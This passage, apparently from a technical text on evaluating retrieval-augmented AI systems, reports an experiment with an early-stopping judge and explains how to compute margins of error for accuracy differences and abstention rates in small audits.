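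Luo then trained a more cautious judge that also lists missing information, in the style of *S2G-RAG*. On 800 new questions, it reduced searches from 2,081 to 2,004, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%, within the two-point loss he had accepted beforehand. But of the 69 times the judge stopped a run early, 27 came at points where the test prompt could not yet produce the correct answer. Most of these early stops did no visible damage, often because Search-R1 would have been wrong anyway. Only six answers went from right to wrong, and one went from wrong to right. The 3.7% reduction in searches doesn't account for the computation needed to run the 2-billion-parameter judge, so the system as a whole may have used more computation than before.

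An audit needs enough questions to make its figures meaningful. Luo's cautious judge was right in 91% of its decisions to stop during validation, but there were only 11 of them, and the rate fell to 62% in the main test. When two systems answer the same $n$ questions, what matters is how often exactly one of them is right. If only the first is right $b$ times and only the second $c$ times, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a margin of error of roughly

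$$\pm\frac{2\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

In DoorDash's test on 2,335 rare shopping queries, only the gateway was right on 76 queries and only built-in search was right on 72. The difference in accuracy is 0.17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point, so the test can't show which system is more accurate, but a large difference is unlikely. With 200 unanswerable questions, as in the invented example, an abstention rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 90%, but not to choose between two fixes whose rates differ by a few points.
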